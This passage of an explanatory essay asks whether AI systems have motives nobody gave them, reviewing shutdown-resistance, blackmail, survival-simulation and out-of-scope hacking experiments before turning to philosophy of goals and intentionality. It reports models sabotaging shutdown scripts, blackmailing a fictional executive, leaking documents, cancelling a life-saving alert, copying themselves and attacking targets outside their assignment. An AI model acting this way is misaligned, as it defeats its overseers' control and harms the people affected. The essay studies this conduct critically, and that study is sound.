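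A simple calculation illustrates Berglas's argument. Suppose one AI system doubles its numbers in every generation, and another grows 1 per cent more slowly because it uses some of its resources to make paperclips. If they start out equal, the paperclip makers will make up about 27 per cent of the total after 100 generations and about one in 23,000 after 1,000. Even a slight interest in something other than growth can eventually eliminate a system if the competition never ends and no system can stop the others.

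The argument is weaker for a system that plans ahead. If the paperclip maker understands the competition, it can put off making paperclips until it has won, and it will grow as fast as its rival in the meantime. Selection acts on what systems do, so it can't distinguish a system that wants to survive for its own sake from one that wants to survive so it can make paperclips later. Competition would then produce systems that behave as though survival were their goal, while their final goals could remain as varied as before.

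An AGI might understand very well what led to its being copied. A general goal of self-perpetuation would be more useful to such a system than to animals, which had no way of working out what would spread their genes. Berglas could therefore be right even though billions of years of competition gave animals hunger and fear rather than a single overriding goal of self-perpetuation.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that highly intelligent systems would remain subject to blind competition. People have already freed themselves and their livestock from much of it, and a superintelligent system would presumably be better able to plan its own development. Whether such systems could escape competition depends on whether they could coordinate or one of them could dominate, since a single system can't end a competition just by recognizing that it is wasteful.

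It is also unclear whether the individual system or its design would be perpetuating itself. Selection among AI systems favours designs that spread, and a design can spread through successors that replace it. A system that helped its makers build a better version, and then let them shut it down, might leave far more descendants than one that resisted shutdown. Pacific salmon persist in a similar way, through offspring, although the adults die after spawning.

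## Do present AI systems show motives that nobody gave them?

Selection among AI systems may take years to have any effect, but researchers can already test whether present systems have motives of their own by putting them in situations where such motives would change their behavior. Most of these experiments concern survival. Researchers give a language model a task, let it find out that someone is about to switch it off or replace it, and record what it does next.

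### Five explanations for one act

A model that blocks a shutdown does not necessarily have a motive that nobody gave it. Good evidence of such a motive would be behaviour that serves a goal absent from the model's instructions, recurs in very different settings, and persists when researchers reword the prompt. A single transcript can't meet the last two conditions.

Suppose a model that keeps a company's accounts copies itself to another machine an hour before its scheduled deletion. Its operator may have told it to keep the accounts running at any cost, or it may have inferred that it couldn't finish the accounts if it were deleted. Training may have left it with a habit of making backups before any deletion, or it may have continued the text in front of it as a story about a computer that escapes. It may also have had a drive to preserve itself. The copying looks the same in each case,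 but researchers can try to tell the explanations apart by changing the situation.

| Explanation | What should stop the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Removing or rewording the instruction |
| Instrumental reasoning | Removing the task, or letting the model finish it first |
| Trained habit | Removing the cues that the situation shares with training |
| Imitation | Changing the story, or the character that the model plays in it |
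| A drive for self-preservation | Removing the threat, while the other changes make much less difference |

These explanations can combine. For example, training could leave a model with a habit of finishing whatever it starts, and the model could then reason that it has to keep running to finish.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next problem. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per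 cent of the time.

Thorstad does not find this very surprising, since the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and gave them no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt the work. The runs in which the user also told the model to allow a shutdown are more informative. This instruction reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the researchers specified that the instruction applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when they wrote that the instruction took priority over any other.

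Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a run as compliant only if the model went straight ahead with the command that would shut it down. A model that looked around first and then complied was counted as failing.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
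|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but someone will also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

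The last row is the best evidence against a drive for self-preservation, because such a drive should operate after the maths as well as during it. Instrumental reasoning predicts this result, since a model that has submitted its answers has no reason to stay on, just as LeCun said of a robot that had delivered its coffee. In the runs where Gemini did not comply despite the warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress.

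The threat to wipe the model is a weaker test than it seems, because the researchers added it to the clearest instruction, which already produced complete compliance. The test would not have detected a mild preference for survival that always gave way to a clear order. A better test would have added the threat to the version with 84 per cent compliance, to see whether compliance fell. The researchers accept that their results leave room for such a mild preference.

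Some of the resistance may also have come from a misunderstanding. A second model classified Gemini's reasoning as showing uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without a warning. The figure was 89 per cent in the smaller number of non-compliant runs with a warning.

An independent replication supports DeepMind's finding about wording. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety projects for learners, a participant ran Palisade's test on o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, although its system prompt told it to allow a shutdown. Palisade had reported 23.4 per cent for the same condition. With DeepMind's wording, the model never resisted in another 100 runs, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

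Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen, Grok 4. The result for o4-mini weakens this argument a little, because that model often resisted when the instruction was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. His stronger point is that this is a single study of a single task, in which no model could have caused significant harm.

In the discussion below DeepMind's post, one critic objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The critic argued that the models had apparently recognised that a shutdown would interfere with their task, which is the reasoning that worries people, and that a clear instruction had merely outweighed it. The critic added that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with some task. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow kind of instrumental reasoning, in which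 a model given a particular task recognises that this shutdown would stop it from finishing. The researcher saw no sign in the results of a general tendency to stay in operation, which training might produce and which would not depend on the current task.

The critic and the researcher disagree less than it appears, since Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance mostly to the task and not to a wish to survive. The experiments therefore support Omohundro's claim that a given goal can lead to self-protection, and do so in ordinary commercial models. The resistance doesn't meet the first condition for a motive that nobody gave, because the model was protecting work that somebody had given it.

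Grok 4's 72 per cent still needs an explanation. Instrumental reasoning explains why the model would prefer to stay on while it had problems to solve, but not why it put the problems ahead of an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Training on hard tasks may produce a general persistence, which could explain this. Nobody would have asked for that persistence, but it would be a drive to complete tasks, so a model with no unfinished task would let people switch it off.

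### Blackmail in an invented company

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known experiment. A model handles a fictional company's e-mail and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon. Nobody suggests blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In another scenario a model could leak confidential documents, and in a third it could cancel an emergency alert on which an executive's life depended.

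Lynch and colleagues varied whether the model had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction and whether it faced replacement. The 96 per cent figure comes from a version with both conditions, where blackmail would protect both the goal and the model. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that either condition alone could be enough to lead to blackmail. Some models resorted to it even when their replacement would have exactly the same goals. A planner that cared only about its goal would lose little from such a replacement, like the coffee robot that expects a second robot to finish the errand.

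The same paper cites a study by Gomez (2025) in which two models produced coercive messages with neither a goal conflict nor an imminent threat. This result is equally hard to explain by a survival motive or by instrumental reasoning. A habit or an imitation of human scheming explains it more easily.

Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, ran the three scenarios again on six models whose parameters are public. They varied whether the model had a stated goal, an implied goal or none, and whether it faced replacement or only new restrictions. They had no version without a threat. The results for Qwen3.5-27B, from 25 runs of each version, show the largest contrasts:

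| Goal and threat | Blackmailed | Leaked documents | Cancelled the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal, replacement | 76% | 96% | 56% |
| Stated goal, restrictions | 76% | 96% | 64% |
| Implied goal, replacement | 76% | 68% | 12% |
| No goal, replacement | 64% | 4% | 0% |

The goal accounted for most of the leaking and most of the cancelled alerts. In the last row, where the model faced replacement but had no goal, it leaked documents only once and never cancelled the alert. The other models also leaked less often without a goal, and the average rate across all six models fell from 55 per cent to 5. This is what one would expect if the models were reasoning from a goal they had been given. The leaking scenario also included something close to an instruction, because an outsider asked for the documents.

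The results for blackmail were different. Qwen3.5-27B blackmailed the executive in 16 of 25 runs without a goal and in 19 of 25 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The given goal therefore explains little of the model's blackmail, and imitation, habit and self-preservation remain possible explanations.

The alert scenario provides evidence against a general drive for self-preservation, which should have given the model a reason to get rid of the executive there too. A stronger objection to killing than to blackmail seems unlikely to explain the difference, because the model cancelled the alert in more than half of the runs when it had a stated goal. Whatever led it to blackmail without a goal seems to have been specific to the blackmail scenario.

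Qwen3.5 also came out in February 2026, months after Anthropic published its results. It may have learned from reports of the experiment that an AI in this situation blackmails the executive. Those reports can't fully explain the behavior, since Claude Opus 4 did the same before any had been published.

The other five models hardly ever blackmailed anyone. Four never did in the unaltered tests, and the smaller Qwen model did so in at most 2 runs out of 25, so not every language model picks up a willingness to blackmail. Lasnier and colleagues used only one prompt for each version, so their rates don't show whether the behaviour would persist if the wording changed.

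### Agents that could run out of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents in a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. Each agent used one unit of energy to stay where it was and two to move, and gained 50 by reaching an energy source. It could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or attack another agent and take its energy. The prompt gave the agents no goal, but it included the rule that an agent without energy would die.

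In the harshest version, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. An agent that did nothing would last about 20 steps. Killing the other agent could at most double that time.

OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half of theirs. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami call this the first empirical evidence of genuine survival instincts in such agents.

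A second experiment gave the agents the task of collecting treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one version the way was safe, and in the other the agent had to cross an area of poison, with a warning in the prompt that stepping on it would soon be fatal.

| Model | Attacked when energy was scarce | Went for the treasure, safe route | Went for the treasure, through poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
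| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |

If a single survival drive caused both results, the models that killed for energy should also have avoided the poison. Only GPT-4o clearly did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross, but it also usually gave away energy that it needed to stay alive. Most of the models therefore fail the kind of test that the second condition requires.

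Avoiding the poison has a simpler explanation. An agent that cares only about the treasure still has no reason to set out if it expects to die before reaching it. The prompt said "soon" without giving a time. Some models may also have read the warning as an instruction to stay away.

The wording affected the results of the energy experiment too. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half of the trials. They take the fall in GPT-4o's rate as a sign that its earlier aggression was genuine, since a model treating the scenario as a game should have attacked more freely. But the result fits imitation at least as well, because the added sentence changes the kind of text the model is continuing.

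Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported averages imply only six trials of each kind. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time.

The prompt also wasn't neutral, even though it set no goal. It listed each agent's age, parent and descendants, mentioned killing other agents to get their energy, and asked the agent to describe its thoughts and feelings. A person reading it would probably take it for a game about staying alive, and a model trained on people's writing might too. Where energy was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents also reproduced without being told to, although each offspring took 150 units of energy that the parent could have kept. Unlike a drive to survive, a model's idea of how living things behave would explain this.

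Masumori and Ikegami themselves offer a similar explanation. They think human writing contains so much reasoning about survival that models absorb it as part of sensible behaviour. If so, natural selection has influenced these models indirectly, by shaping the drives of the people who wrote the texts. The models would have acquired patterns of survival behaviour even though nothing in their own history depended on whether they survived.

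### Is the model playing a part?

Boudry, writing for Human Progress, gives the same kind of explanation for the blackmail. Models like Claude are very good at continuing stories, and the e-mails in Anthropic's experiment set up a story with an obvious next step. They included an affair for the model to find, and colleagues discussed the shutdown as though a friend were about to die. Boudry thinks it would have been surprising if the model had not produced something like a desperate attempt to save its life. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who holds that such behaviours are not "properties inherent to models" but role-play that depends heavily on context. A model in a story about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romance in a romantic novel.

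In April 2026, Quanta Magazine applied this argument to a story Hinton had told in a lecture. He said that researchers told a chatbot they would replace it, and then found that it had copied itself to the other server. He concluded that it really didn't want them to shut it down. The magazine traced the story to Apollo Research's renewable-energy test, whose prompt also told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and to repeat the goal at every step. A company e-mail then explained that the model's replacement would not pursue renewable energy, and spelled out how the model might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's published account of Claude 4.

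The instruction explains most of what happened in Apollo's test. The magazine's claim that a human told the chatbot to care about its shutdown is slightly overstated, because the prompt told it to care about renewable energy. The model still had to connect that goal with the threat, which took a little instrumental reasoning. But the researchers supplied the goal, the threat and the means, so the test is no evidence that the model had a motive nobody gave it.

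Anthropic's later research supports the role-play explanation of the blackmail more directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether it was a side effect of training for ability, or whether safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. When the model acted alone in a company's e-mail system, it fell back on what it had learned from human stories about how an AI behaves in that situation.

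One test varied the name of the AI character in the story. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the character had another name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. If the misbehavior came from a drive of the model's own, it should not depend on the character's name.

They also trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less often. A larger set of stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. By contrast, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI giving good reasons for its choice, the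 rate fell to about 3 per cent.

These results fit the view that Claude 4 was imitating fictional AIs. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The effect of the stories is weaker evidence for this view than the effect of the name, because good examples might also have weakened a real drive.

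According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Since the later models are more capable, this shows that the behaviour was not an inevitable consequence of intelligence. It is less clear how far the result generalises to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on.

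*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* points out that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed significantly more often when it treated the scenario as real in its private notes than when it treated it as a test. This seems to count against role-play as an explanation. The paper suggests instead that a model learns to comply as a way of managing threats, and turns to controlling people when compliance no longer protects it. But a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well, whatever it would otherwise do. And a character in a story normally takes the story to be real, so a model that was fully in character might write that the scenario is real. The difference is hard to interpret without a way to change what the model believes, such as the matched documents that Højmark and colleagues used.

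Role-play is a good explanation for the blackmail and for much of what GPT-4o did in the simulated world. It is less convincing for Palisade's experiment, which used a list of maths problems with no villain or affair, although Gemini's treatment of the shutdown as a possible puzzle is a mild form of role-play. It explains very little of the result with OpenAI's o3, whose honesty came to depend on what it believed its grader rewarded.

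Boudry agrees with Mitchell that a system playing a role can still do real harm, because he finds current agents unpredictable and often incoherent. Playing a role also does not always rule out having a motive. If a model played the same ambitious character whatever the setting or prompt, that role would meet all three conditions for a motive that nobody gave. However, the experiments so far suggest that models change roles easily.

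### When agents went beyond the test

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning in August. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

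The agents were told to do well at a hacking test, which explains why they attacked something but not why they chose a target nobody had assigned. Instrumental reasoning could explain that choice, since an agent that wants a high score benefits from knowing how it gets one. A habit from training could also explain it, since training had rewarded whatever satisfied a grader. These two explanations are hard to separate because the agents were still taking the test. Imitation of stories about hackers may have influenced their methods, but it seems less likely to explain their choice of target, since those stories are seldom about scoring rules.

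METR's judgement supports the suspicion, until then based mostly on experiments like those with o3, that reinforcement learning can make models care about graders. It doesn't support a drive for self-preservation, because knowing how a scorer works doesn't keep an agent running. The 700 agents are also far from 700 independent cases, since they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, and many may have joined because others had already begun.

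In later tests, models went beyond their authorised scope. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

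The rate of unrequested attacks alone can't establish that a model has a motive nobody gave it. The model may have attacked other targets because that helped with its assignment, in which case its goal came from the people who ran the test. The increase between the two models could reflect a stronger tendency to do whatever finishes a job, or a greater ability to complete attacks that both models attempted. DeepMind's control suggests a test in which researchers give the model an assignment it can easily finish within its scope, then watch what it does afterwards. If it still attacked other targets after finishing, neither its instructions nor reasoning from them would explain why.

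## Can a goal given by a designer be the system's own, or does that take a living body?

Suppose a future test found a model that kept attacking other systems after finishing its assignment. Some philosophers would still deny that the model wanted anything, because they think a machine's goals belong to the people who made it. Daniel Dennett argued against this view in 1987 with a story about a robot.

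A woman wants to see the 25th century, and the only way to live that long is to lie unconscious in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about 400 years, and she can't rely on her descendants to provide them. A fixed building might end up in the path of a new motorway, so she has the capsule built into a giant robot that can move away from danger and search for energy. Because she will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it also has to decide when to compete with their robots and when to ally with them.

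The robot's one given goal is to keep her safe. To achieve it, the robot will set itself goals that its designers never foresaw. Some of these may take a century, and some may be bad for her. A different robot might even persuade it to put another mission ahead of keeping her safe.

Dennett expected philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle to say that this robot would only behave as if it had goals. They divided intentionality, the property of being about something, into original and derived kinds. An encyclopedia article is about Peru only because of what its writers and readers do with it, so its intentionality is derived. A goal is about the outcome that would satisfy it, and on this view the robot's goal of finding energy is derived from its owner.

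Dennett replied that people stand to their genes as the robot stands to the woman in the capsule. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as survival machines for genes. People nevertheless want many things that do nothing for their genes. The argument has four steps:

1. People form goals with brains that they owe to natural selection, an outside process that favoured those brains because they helped genes to spread.
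2. People's goals are nevertheless their own.
3. So a goal can be someone's own even if its ultimate source lies outside them.
4. So the robot's goals may be its own, even though their ultimate source is its designers.

The argument removes one reason for denying that the robot has goals of its own, but it doesn't show that the robot has whatever makes human goals real. Dennett went further than the four steps require. He thought that nobody's intentionality is original, and that when two interpretations of a state fit equally well, no deeper fact settles which is right. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed the comparison with survival machines, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

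Critics can rightly point out that the robot's owner has a goal she could lend to the robot, while genes have no goals to lend. Dennett acknowledged that conscious engineers design the robot with foresight and that nobody designs an animal. But this difference can't settle whether the robot's goal is its own. Shepherds deliberately bred border collies to herd, and the urge to herd still belongs to the dog. If the robot lacks something the dog has, it can't be an origin free of anyone's intentions, because the dog lacks that too. Philosophers have proposed two main candidates, a certain kind of history and a living body.

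### Functions that come from history

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. A common explanation is that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, while the noise contributed nothing. This also explains how a heart can malfunction, since a heart that can't pump is still supposed to. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys attempts to explain what a mental state is about in the same way, by what the state, or the system that produces it, was selected to do.

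In an early version from the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This definition covers too much. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip lets the current through him, and he is still gripping because the current runs through him. By Wright's definition, the function of his grip is to let the current through. Later theorists therefore usually require a history of selection, or of something similar, such as learning.

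Fred Dretske thought that the history that matters for action is learning within one lifetime. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird has a visual state that tends to occur when a red pellet is present. When eating the pellets turns out well, learning connects that state to pecking, partly because of this correlation. From then on, according to Dretske, a thought about the pellets governs the bird's behaviour. A thermostat also has an internal state that varies with the temperature, but its manufacturer, rather than learning, connected that state to the boiler.

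Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning but could not have it when first switched on. The giant robot might therefore start with borrowed goals and gain its own during its early years of searching for energy. Fodor objected that any line between learning a meaning and having one would be arbitrary. This is a problem for a theory that needs a precise moment when the goals become the system's own, but not for the claim that a system can gradually come to have its own goals.

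Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Training connected the internal patterns that go along with pictures of pandas to the output "panda", so AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. But it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training supplied the correct answer each time.

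In reinforcement learning, a system's actions affect the situations it faces next. A move in a video game may score nothing but still be worth making because it lets the player score later. Butlin proposes that a system has goals only if it learned its behaviour through a process sensitive to this kind of usefulness. The box-opening agent of Singh and colleagues would meet this condition, because its learning rule assigned value to the steps that led to each reward.

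This proposal has some surprising consequences:

- A planner whose programmers wrote its description of the world has no goals in this sense, because it learned nothing.
- A network trained by reinforcement learning keeps its goals after engineers fix its parameters, because its history still explains what it does.
- A second network, trained only to copy the first one's moves, has no goals, even if it makes exactly the same moves.

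Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models trained only to predict text are not agents, because their outputs in training don't affect their later inputs. Many current models have also been trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, where an early action determines what the model sees next. By the same criteria, such a model could have goals, although much of its ability still comes from text prediction. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin goes further, arguing that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

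### What was it selected for, and what is it after?

History may show that a system has a goal without showing what the goal is. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, most of which were food when frogs were evolving. Fodor asked whether the signal in the frog's brain is about a fly or about anything small, dark and moving, because responding to either would have fed the frog equally well. The philosopher Karen Neander answers that it is about something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value and so can't have been selected for responding to it. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the signal is about food, because the systems that use it benefited the frog only when the thing the frog swallowed was food.

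The CoinRun agents raise the same problem, because in training the coin was always at the end of the level. On an approach like Neander's, if training never made an agent sensitive to the coin itself, its goal was something like the end of the level. On an approach like Millikan's, its goal was the coin, and it made a mistake when it ran past the coin. The first answer is more useful for predicting where the agent will run next.

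A tendency can therefore have one purpose while the creature that has it pursues another. Sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, for instance, but a couple who use contraception are not failing at a goal of their own. Accounts based on history provide a standard of success, and that standard can come from outside, much as a designer's objective does. These accounts show that a trained system can have a purpose even when its owner no longer intends one, but they are less good at showing what the system itself is trying to do.

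Dennett's drinks machine clearly shows this dependence on outside circumstances. A machine designed to accept American quarters will also accept quarter-balboas from Panama, because for years American mints struck both coins from the same metal stock. If a company in Panama chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, an American quarter becomes the wrong coin, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought human thoughts were no different in principle. That is hard to accept for goals, since a change of ownership doesn't seem able to change what someone wants.

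### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson posed the best-known problem for accounts based on history. He imagines that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, seems to greet his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson grants that nobody can tell the difference, but he insists that there is one, because Swampman can't recognise people he has never met.

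Millikan had gone further three years earlier, writing that an accidental double of a person would have "no ideas, no beliefs, no intentions, no aspirations, no fears, and no hopes". In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) explains that Swampman's organs have no functions because he has no ancestors. Thinking would be no more his brain's function than making good soup for a cannibal.

She also argues that psychology doesn't apply to Swampman. Dissecting one frog teaches a student about other frogs because frogs inherit their genes from earlier frogs and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Human beings resemble each other for similar reasons. Swampman resembles Davidson because their bodies have the same structure, and Davidson resembles other people because of their shared descent, but only chance connects Swampman to people in general.

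This is hard to believe about thirst. After a day without water, Swampman's mouth would be dry and he would go to the tap, and if somebody blocked his way he would try to get round them. Dretske tried to weaken such intuitions with another accident, in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old car. Its fuel gauge needle doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. Dretske thinks it would be a mistake to call the gauge broken, however tempting, because nobody designed it to measure anything. He suggests that we are similarly misled when we see desires in Swampman.

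Another reply is that intuitions can't decide the question. People in 1700 would have called a liquid water if it looked and tasted like water, but they would have been wrong if its chemical composition was different. Likewise, perhaps Swampman's inner states only look like desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that consciousness makes this reply harder to accept. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman sees red when Davidson would have. It would then presumably seem to him that something is red, and this looks like a state that is about something. Felt thirst raises the same difficulty.

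*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes a middle position, on which the content of a state depends on why the structure involved continues to exist. Swampman's heart forms by accident, but if it still exists a week later, that is partly because it has been pumping blood. On this view, he could start acquiring functions soon after leaving the swamp.

Something similar could in principle happen with software. A faulty program could fill a disk with random digits that happen to match the parameters of a model that took months to train. On a strict historical account, only the trained model could have goals, even though both would behave identically if given control of a server. Ordinary copies of a trained model are different because they are made from the original and can share its history.

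### Needs that come from staying alive

Defenders of the other main position focus less on a system's past than on what it must do now to keep existing. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship serves a purpose but doesn't have one, because hitting or missing makes no difference to the torpedo. An animal dies unless it keeps taking in matter and energy. Jonas thought that this constant possibility of failure gives a living thing a stake in what happens to it.

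The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production autopoiesis. A cell's chemical reactions make the molecules that carry out those reactions and the membrane that holds them together. Varela later helped found the enactive approach in cognitive science, which traces perception and thought to such self-maintaining processes. Enactivists can explain that sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium uses it to rebuild itself, without mentioning a designer or even natural selection.

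Self-production alone doesn't explain why one situation is better than another for a creature that survives in both. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005) adds the condition of adaptivity. An adaptive organism regulates itself according to whether its condition is approaching the limits within which it can live. Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that a cell must let matter in to rebuild itself but must also keep itself separate from its surroundings, so it is always adjusting what passes through its membrane.

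The biologist Johannes Jaeger has applied a similar argument to AI. He argues that organisms can have goals of their own because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm works towards a target and in an environment that somebody else has defined. Computer engineers also keep software as independent of hardware as they can. An organism has no such separation, because its activity continually rebuilds its body. Jaeger therefore thinks that current AI can imitate agency but not possess it.

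On these views, Dennett's robot comes closer than a chatbot to having goals of its own, because its search for energy keeps it running. But if its parts come from a factory and do not maintain one another, it is more like a torpedo on a very long mission, and its goals are not its own, whoever designed it.

Di Paolo does not rule out artificial agents. He told Quanta Magazine that an AI would care about its survival only if it had a body, though not necessarily a human-shaped one. Its parts would have to depend on one another and on exchanges with the outside, with no guarantee that these relations would continue. A language model doesn't meet this condition, because its parameters stay the same whether its answer is good or terrible.

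He imagined a robot that keeps its skills only by using them. Using them can make it overheat, so it must also control its temperature and energy, which requires the same skills. If given a task, such a robot might ask whether the task could wait until tomorrow. If someone wanted to send it to Mars, it might say the trip was too risky and suggest that they go instead.

### Must self-preservation come first?

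The Quanta Magazine essay concludes that, on the enactive approach, Hinton can't be right that a machine would derive the goal of survival from its other goals, because self-preservation would have to be the core goal. Di Paolo said that a system that intrinsically cared "would care more fundamentally about existing" than about completing its user's goals.

This could mean that nothing matters to a system unless the system has to maintain itself, or that a system with goals of its own will put its survival ahead of everything else. Honeybees that die from stinging and parents who run into burning houses for their children are strong evidence against the second claim. Enactivists need only the first, and they can explain such cases by saying that concerns which began with self-maintenance can grow to include other bees or other people.

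Hinton's argument survives in a modified form without the second claim. If Di Paolo is right that a coffee robot doesn't care about coffee, Hinton would be wrong to call its self-protection a will to live. But the robot would still be a planner, so it would prevent a shutdown whenever doing so helped its objective more than it hindered it.

It is also hard to say exactly how precarious a system has to be. Suppose an AI agent has to earn the money for its own server, and the hosting company will delete it if its account runs out. What it says now affects whether it continues to exist. Holders of the enactive view could answer that the agent's activity doesn't produce or repair its parts, since it pays somebody else to do that. This is a better answer than saying that its parameters don't decay when it does nothing. A file can sit in storage for years and then run exactly as before, but frozen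 embryos also survive for years with almost no metabolism, and they go on to become people with concerns of their own.

Even this answer has a problem. People with kidney failure depend on machines and nurses to help keep them alive, and nobody thinks their desires are less real as a result. The requirement must therefore allow for a good deal of outside help, which makes it harder to say why the self-funding agent gets too much.

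### Rewards that depend on a set point

One way to test the view is to give an artificial agent something like bodily needs. Reinforcement learning normally starts with a reward and doesn't explain where it comes from. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield see this as a gap when reinforcement learning is used to model animals, since animals don't receive a reward function from outside. They review theories in which an animal tracks its current and desired internal states.

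Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a formula. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions such as temperature and blood glucose within narrow limits. Each condition has a set point, its ideal value. Keramati and Gutkin define drive as the distance of the whole internal state from its set points:

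D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

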